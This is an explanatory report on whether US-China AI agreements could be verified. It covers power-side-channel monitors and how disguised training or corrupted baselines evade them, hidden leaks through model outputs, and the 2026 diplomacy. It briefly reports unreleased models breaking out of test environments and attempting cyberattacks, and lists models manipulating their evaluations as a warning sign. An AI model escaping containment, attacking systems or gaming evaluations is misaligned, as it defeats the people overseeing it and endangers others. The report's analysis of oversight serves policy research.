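More detailed readings can show what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished between training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

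The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat who used them would need more time or more chips.

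In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU during permitted work, which was inference and idling, and set a monitor to flag anything that looked different. He then hid training bursts of five seconds to four minutes in the permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

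This is a very good result, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and nobody was adapting the disguise to beat the monitor. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That estimate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that didn't occur on many chips at once, since large training runs use many chips together.

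A more serious weakness is that the operator could corrupt the recording of permitted work. The monitor can then miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can test the monitor with training they know about, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of corruption.

These sensors are most useful where an agreement bans all training at a site. Baker and colleagues consider this classification too coarse to check rules that allow some training and forbid the rest. An international AGI project could make the job easier by doing all large-scale training itself and limiting members' own data centres to running finished models (inference). *Summary*, a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, proposes chips that can only do inference. Specialised inference chips already on sale might not be enough, because a determined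 government might still manage to train models on them.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combine these tools with older methods in six largely independent layers. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Ready to use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Existing versions are probably hackable | A design flaw could affect millions of chips |
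| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | No | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use, and a trusted computer re-runs samples of the work | No | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Yes | Everyone involved may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Yes | Staff may lie convincingly |
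| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that are ready all depend on people. A whistleblower programme could show employees what their employer had declared, so that they could recognise a false statement. It could also have them meet inspectors regularly in person. Large AI projects have involved many potential informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. But a government could give a secret programme a much smaller, carefully vetted staff, and will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

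Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Chip companies tend to put speed ahead of security, and independent researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading firms' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

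Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. But nobody has a complete method for working out from the outside what a chip computed, and a precise system might need millions of devices, one for every chip.

Many layers of verification help only if they cover every way to cheat. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared data centre but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one. A country trying to avoid detection would build a hidden one, and the chance of catching it would be 40% even with better sensors at declared sites.

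### Whose hardware can both sides trust?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Whether or not the regulator believed the accusation, the summons shows how Beijing might respond to monitoring equipment from an American company. Washington would have the same problem if it had to rely on Huawei's chips for accurate records of what they were used for.

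Inspecting the chips is not enough to verify what a data centre is used for. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

The usual proposal is to leave the AI chips unchanged and build simpler monitoring devices that both sides can vet. Engineers from both countries would agree on one open design and oversee its manufacture. They could scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. Harack and colleagues point out that most of these devices would not need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could make them together in older factories. Keeping the devices off the internet would make it harder to use them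 for spying or sabotage.

Both sides need to be able to trust the computer that re-runs samples of work. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, whether by cable, by radio or carried out by people, so it can be confident that its model stays inside. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

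Cankaya and colleagues found a way to monitor a data centre's outside connections without any processor that both sides have to trust. All traffic passes through a gateway, where one processor computes hashes of it and sends them to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an identical copy of that signal, so it can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. Outgoing messages could also carry hidden information in their timing or in spare fields, so the gateway sends them on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both sides help generate these numbers so that neither can choose them. Inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility.

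The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it doesn't stop the work. The operator could still hide information in the answers its models give to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large site could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They expect that better methods for reproducing a model's answers exactly could reduce the leak.

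### How far off the tools are

Harack and colleagues sound much more optimistic than Baker and colleagues, concluding that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Much of the difference arises because they included agreements that are easier to verify, such as agreements to share knowledge. For data-centre rules, they think verification would first need five years of serious effort, which is close to what Baker and colleagues concluded. The two reports, both published in July 2025, aren't fully independent, since Miles Brundage contributed to both.

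The two groups disagree about which tools to rely on. Harack and colleagues think it may be possible to quickly use the confidential computing features already in some leading chips, which let two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable, and in a 2026 paper Harack also doubts that they would withstand an attack by a government. Harack and colleagues are warier than Baker and colleagues of depending on whistleblowers and interviews. If both groups' doubts are right, neither the chips nor human sources are safe to rely on today, and the best hope is separate devices that engineers have yet to finish.

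Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is ready now. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are still at the research stage, including on-chip counters that measure computing power, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and built-in off-switches. For new features in chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years, so the five-year timetable probably depends on devices outside the chip.

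Harack and colleagues thought a focused effort might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months. Nearly a year later, the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed was still a design. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Ansari also argues that chips which show evidence of tampering, like the seals on nuclear material, would be enough for inspectors, even if the chips could be broken into. A government's laboratories could break into a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive. This standard would not help against a backdoor that a manufacturer put into a whole production run.

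Two pilots are testing the tools on real servers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that taps the network of a rack of H200 chips and re-runs their work. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both pilots but gives no results.

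Amodo also hosted the H200 that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used for their measurements. Their work is a real advance, because in April Ansari reported that nobody had systematically tested this kind of classification against deliberate disguise. But the results don't show that the method works across a whole data centre, where a government would have far more opportunities to interfere.

### Why limits on research are harder to check

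An agreement might also restrict research into better algorithms, to slow the efficiency gains that make compute thresholds less effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce such a restriction and explains why enforcement would be difficult. It cites an investigation of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s fit in one server and could do that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every set of chips this small.

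Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research programme would eventually need to run bigger tests, which inspectors would have a better chance of noticing. By then, though, the programme might already have a list of promising methods.

Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. Scher estimates that the number of researchers who matter is between thousands and tens of thousands, few enough to make interviews and resident auditors practical. He also suggests using AI to review companies' code and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An international project that employed many of these researchers would make them easier to track.

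A ban could be useful even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Algorithms would then presumably improve more slowly, and a limit on computing power would stay effective for longer.

Automating research could make such a ban easier or harder to verify. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. But governments could monitor AI systems at declared sites far more closely than most people would accept for human scientists.

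## How hawks and cooperation advocates weigh trust and verification

Hardly anyone in the dispute over China's membership claims that Washington and Beijing trust each other. Hawks want to keep China out and stay ahead of it, and they see the distrust as a reason not to make a deal. Cooperation advocates want to bring China into a binding arrangement, with inspections built in because of that distrust. Some of the most detailed proposals fit neither label well, and some are for a halt or a slowdown rather than a joint AGI project.

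### Espionage

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the national security firm Gladstone AI, told the podcast host Daniel Faggella that trusting China on AGI is dangerous, that Western laboratories already face espionage, and that slowing China's progress may be vital for making advanced AI safe. Faggella summarises their views in *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*. They also discuss tamper-proof chips as a way to verify an agreement.

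A joint project would give Chinese staff a legitimate reason to be close to things that spies now have to steal. Verification does little to reduce this risk, because a government's theft of a finished model's weights is neither of the violations inspectors would look for.

Cooperation advocates can reply that the spying is happening while China is outside any project, and that exclusion would give Beijing more reason to steal. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks exclusion would stop espionage, but a weaker one to the worry that membership would make spying easier. That risk depends heavily on what information and equipment each member can access.

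Slowing China down gives the project a bigger lead, which makes cheating easier to deter, but the methods used can also make China's chips harder to count. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it builds up its own supply. Rented chips were probably the easiest part of China's computing power to monitor, and Chinese-made chips are among the hardest.

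### China as a junior member

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It encourages China to join afterwards as a non-founding member. Forethought leaves China off the list of founders because it presumes the United States would refuse, and leaves Taiwan off partly to make Chinese membership more likely.

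China would have little power in this project. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to non-founding members, including companies. Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would hold 67%, just over two-thirds, so even if China bought every available share, it could not block a decision they all supported, though it could help block one if a founder voted against it.

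The design also limits what China could take. All the project's data centres would be in founding countries, and only founders would hold the shutdown switches and the pieces of the encrypted model weights. This partly addresses the Harrises' concern about espionage, although staff could still take home what they had learned.

The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same proposal, makes verification necessary whether or not China joins. Members may not train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval and oversight. A non-member is in good standing only if it has "verifiably" stayed below the same limit, and it then receives a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models. Countries that fail this test lose all AI-related trade. Inspectors would therefore have much the same job in both cases, but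 the draft does not explain how they would do it. Membership would make the job harder in one respect, because members may buy frontier chips and China would have more of them to account for.

Forethought prefers democratic control for reasons that have little to do with verification. It expects democracies to be more willing to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade, and it thinks a coalition of them is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country. Inspectors in Chinese data centres could not settle whether Beijing should have a large vote on how to use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Forethought acknowledges that its version is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations would be, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It holds the whole proposal tentatively, and has become more hesitant about an international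 project since first drafting the proposal.

### A halt led by both rivals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats China's participation as essential. The draft agreement, written at MIRI, would stop the race to superintelligence without setting up a joint project to build it. The paper mentions a "globally-monitored" project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt, perhaps decades later.

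Some cooperation advocates want China included because they think superintelligence built with methods like today's could escape human control and kill everyone, whichever country built it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On this view, leaving China out would not remove the danger.

The two countries would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to put them in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24, so someone using 16 unmonitored chips could break the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the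 ban.

The draft is designed for countries that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough, because "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips" and the United States will assume the same about China. The agreement would therefore support each country's own verification effort, so that neither would have to take an international inspector's word for what the other was doing.

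Hawks will object that the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks, along with leaks of sensitive information during inspections and some added risk of authoritarian abuse, but they accept these because they think the race is worse. The disagreement here is about which danger is larger, so a hawk who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and the chance of Chinese dominance at 30% would reject an agreement even if every chip in China were visible to inspectors.

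The halt's success depends heavily on verification. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their proposal would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then. That looks optimistic given how much computing power a government might hide. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would break the 10^24 FLOP ban in three days and could keep running for months. The halt could still work despite such a violation if dangerous systems need far more computation than the site could supply, and if the draft's restrictions on research keep that requirement from falling. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that leaders might weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suspicion could therefore end the halt even if nobody had cheated.

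### A pact that does not need trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, asks for much less. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development they would slow or pause if those signs appear. They would not have to agree about censorship, military use or values, because neither country benefits from AI that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

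Wagman writes that "perfect verification is impossible." She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is rational. This is the same deterrence standard, and it has the same weakness against a reckless government.

Wagman's choice of warning signs creates another difficulty. She suggests watching for AI that does more AI research by itself, models that try to manipulate their evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual growth in computing power, and development practices that make AI systems harder for people to oversee. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing the growth in computing power, but most of the other signs occur inside a laboratory. Wagman concedes that independent evaluators working there would not solve the problem between rival states. Her pact might be easier to negotiate than a ban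 on large training runs, but it would probably be harder to verify.

### Who would change their mind?

If verification is really a crux, people should change sides when it gets better or worse. There are four cases to consider.

| | China inside the project | China outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification works** | Members can catch a secret Chinese programme, but share influence and know-how with China | Members can catch a secret programme and keep their work to themselves, provided China has signed a separate agreement |
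| **Verification does not work** | China can use what it learns in a programme that nobody detects | Members race against a rival they can see only from a distance |

Working verification would remove the fear of a secret programme, but it would not resolve the Harrises' concern about espionage or change Forethought's preference for democratic control. Scher and colleagues already want China included. The people who would move towards including China are those whose main objection is that it would cheat, and even they might stop at a separate agreement, since working verification would make that safer too.

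If verification does not work, Scher and colleagues would lose a central part of their plan, so verification comes close to deciding whether a halt like theirs makes sense. Someone who mainly fears a race might still want China in the project, because excluding it would let the race continue and give outsiders less access to what China is building. A hawk would see the resulting uncertainty as another reason to stay ahead.

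A simple model shows why the quality of verification settles less than people expect. Let p_in and p_out be the chances of catching a secret Chinese programme in time with China inside and outside the project. Let H_in and H_out be the expected harm from such a programme if nobody would catch it, B the other benefits of membership (such as a calmer race) and C the other costs (such as espionage and shared power). Admitting China is better when

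(1 − p_out)H_out − (1 − p_in)H_in + B > C.

Suppose H_out is 100, and know-how from the project raises H_in to 130. Suppose also that the chance of detection is 30% if China stays outside and signs nothing, and 60% if it joins and accepts inspections. The expected harm is then 70 with China outside and 52 with it inside, so membership reduces expected harm by 18. But if China stays outside and accepts the same inspections under a separate treaty, the expected harm outside falls to 40, and membership increases it by 12. With perfect verification, the expected harm is zero in either case, and the decision depends entirely on B and C.

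The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The verification argument for membership depends on how much membership would improve verification, and most of the improvement comes from China's consent to inspections, which it could give without joining. Verification is therefore a reason to admit China mainly if Beijing would refuse inspections unless it could join.

### What China would accept

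Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Their argument concerns an agreement on pace, but it also applies to a joint project. Forethought's version would give China at most 23% of the equity and no control over the hardware, which looks much like permanent second place. MIRI's draft gives the two countries equal standing on its council, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

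If Goldstein and Salib are right, better inspection technology won't bring China into an agreement it considers unequal. Their threat is also hard to reconcile with the hawks' advice to slow China as an end in itself. A threat gives Beijing a reason to sign only if signing would bring relief, and Washington can't offer relief if it is determined to hold China back regardless.

Forethought's more generous offer of chips, profits and trade might persuade a government that expects to lose the race, but it would be less attractive to one that expects to catch up or doubts that an American majority would keep its promises.

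### What happened in 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" through action inside companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including with China. Goldstein and Salib report that the leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development the same month, after incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Wagman thinks it was fair to ask whether companies leading a race had a commercial motive for slowing it, but finds that suspicion much harder to sustain after these events.

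Bessent was not persuaded that governments had to act first. He said the laboratories were responsible for what their systems did and could slow down whenever they liked, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. At the same time, he was negotiating a formal AI dialogue and a hotline for incidents with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called their New York talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade negotiations, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported.

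Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed both ideas when Xi visited Washington later that month. In *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

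Neither side accepted a limit on chips, training or research, so inspectors would have had nothing to verify. The two governments also did not agree to pool any staff, computing power or models, as members of a joint project would. The incident channel depends on each country choosing to report its own accidents. Elias Mercer pointed out in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, observed that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

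ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to go slightly further in November by exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release. Common tests could be useful in a later agreement, since inspectors need to know what they are measuring, but exchanging methods would not give either country a right to check the other's models.

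Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation. It is unclear whether the separate dialogue held its planned November round. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions that round or any discussion of verification.

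Bessent announced one new understanding afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding would also be very hard to verify, because an outside observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it. In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the issues still unresolved.
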